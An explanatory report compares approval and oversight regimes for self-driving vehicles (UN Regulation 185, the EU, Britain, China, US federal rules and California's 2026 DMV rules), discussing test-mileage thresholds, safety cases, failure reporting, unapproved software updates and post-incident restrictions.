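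Countries adopted identical rules under two agreements. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for this mutual recognition. They may incorporate the rules into their own law, but approval in Germany would not allow a manufacturer to sell the vehicle in California.

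The regulation under the 1958 agreement, No. 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Its text is final, but it is probably not yet in force. François Guichard, secretary of the working party that drafted it, expected it to enter into force in January 2027, while UN News said this would happen "roughly one month" after adoption. January is more plausible because the 1958 agreement gives countries six months to object to a new regulation. In September, the working party was still reviewing the guidance on how to interpret the regulation.

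### Approval before and after deployment

| Place | Who judges the evidence | When | Later powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | A national approval authority, with a technical service | Before sale | Order corrections, restrict sales or withdraw approval |
| Britain, under the 2024 act | The transport secretary, through government agencies | Before self-driving use | Change, suspend or withdraw authorisation, and fine the company |
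| China | The industry ministry for vehicle models, and city authorities for robotaxi services | Before public use | Limit areas of operation or suspend permission |
| United States, federal | The manufacturer certifies compliance, and NHTSA investigates defects | Mainly after deployment | Order a recall |
| California | The Department of Motor Vehicles | Before testing and before deployment | Restrict, suspend or revoke a permit |

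An approval granted by one European Union country is valid in all of them. The EU's 2022 rules for automated driving systems limited approvals to small series. UN regulations under the 1958 agreement are also part of this system, either as requirements or as alternatives to EU rules (European Commission, 2025). UN Regulation 185 could therefore give manufacturers another route to approval.

Britain planned to bring its act fully into force in the second half of 2027 and to start a permit scheme for driverless passenger services before then. China has tied some permissions to particular roads. In December 2025 its industry ministry conditionally approved two Level 3 cars, one for congested roads in Chongqing and the other for expressways in Beijing.

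US federal law does not require approval of an automated driving system before deployment. For nearly a decade, NHTSA has encouraged companies to publish safety self-assessments, but it neither approves nor comments on them. Companies have mostly submitted high-level descriptions, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

Expanding a fleet in stages is a compromise between approval in advance and correction afterwards. Salako and Muhammad cite confidence bootstrapping, a method in which failure-free driving at each stage supports a cautious prediction about a limited period ahead. As long as the vehicles keep driving safely, the predictions become more certain and the developer can expand the fleet. The method limits the risk early on, but one software update can weaken the evidence from every earlier stage.

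### California's 2026 rules

California's new rules, approved on 28 April 2026, require approval in advance and allow targeted restrictions afterwards. Developers of cars must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). For heavy lorries, each figure is 500,000. These distances can reveal only gross failures, because even if a car drives 50,000 miles without killing anyone, the zero-failure bound on its death rate is about 5,500 times the American average.

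Most of the argument therefore has to be in the safety case, which must cover malfunctions, functional insufficiencies, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and operation. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can consult outside experts, but it does not receive everything they might want to see. The DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that companies need only describe how their evidence supports the case, because the full evidence may be highly technical and voluminous. It also declined to prescribe one standard because no single overarching standard exists.

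To get a deployment permit, a company must satisfy the DMV that its system poses no "unreasonable risk". Covington notes that the rules do not define the term, which gives officials considerable discretion. The company must sign its submissions under penalty of perjury, which discourages false statements but does little to reveal hazards its engineers have overlooked.

The DMV has also stopped collecting disengagement counts, which it said gave no meaningful safety insight. Companies must instead report failures in which a malfunction or degradation keeps the system from driving reliably and a test driver takes over. This should remove many harmless takeovers from the record. But a detector that misses a pedestrian while every part works as built has arguably not malfunctioned, so a narrow reading of the rule could exclude some of the most important failures of learned software. Separate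 reports of hard braking may catch some of them.

California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists seven changes that require an amended permit, including a new road type, a larger service area and a maximum speed raised by more than 15 mph. Software updates are not on the list, so a company can retrain its pedestrian detector and install it across the fleet without prior DMV approval if it makes none of the listed changes. Requiring approval for every update would delay urgent repairs, but the rules do not require it even for major changes to perception or planning.

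After a failure, the DMV can limit the number of vehicles, their hours, or the roads and weather in which they operate. It can also require a test driver on board. If the danger is imminent, it can impose these limits immediately. The limits can be narrow. The November 2026 ban on Waymo's driverless freeway trips, for example, still allowed its cars to operate on city streets.

To have a restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing how it has corrected the problem. The rules do not specify how much data is enough. A company barred from running driverless vehicles on freeways cannot collect driverless data there, so it has to rely on simulation and supervised tests.
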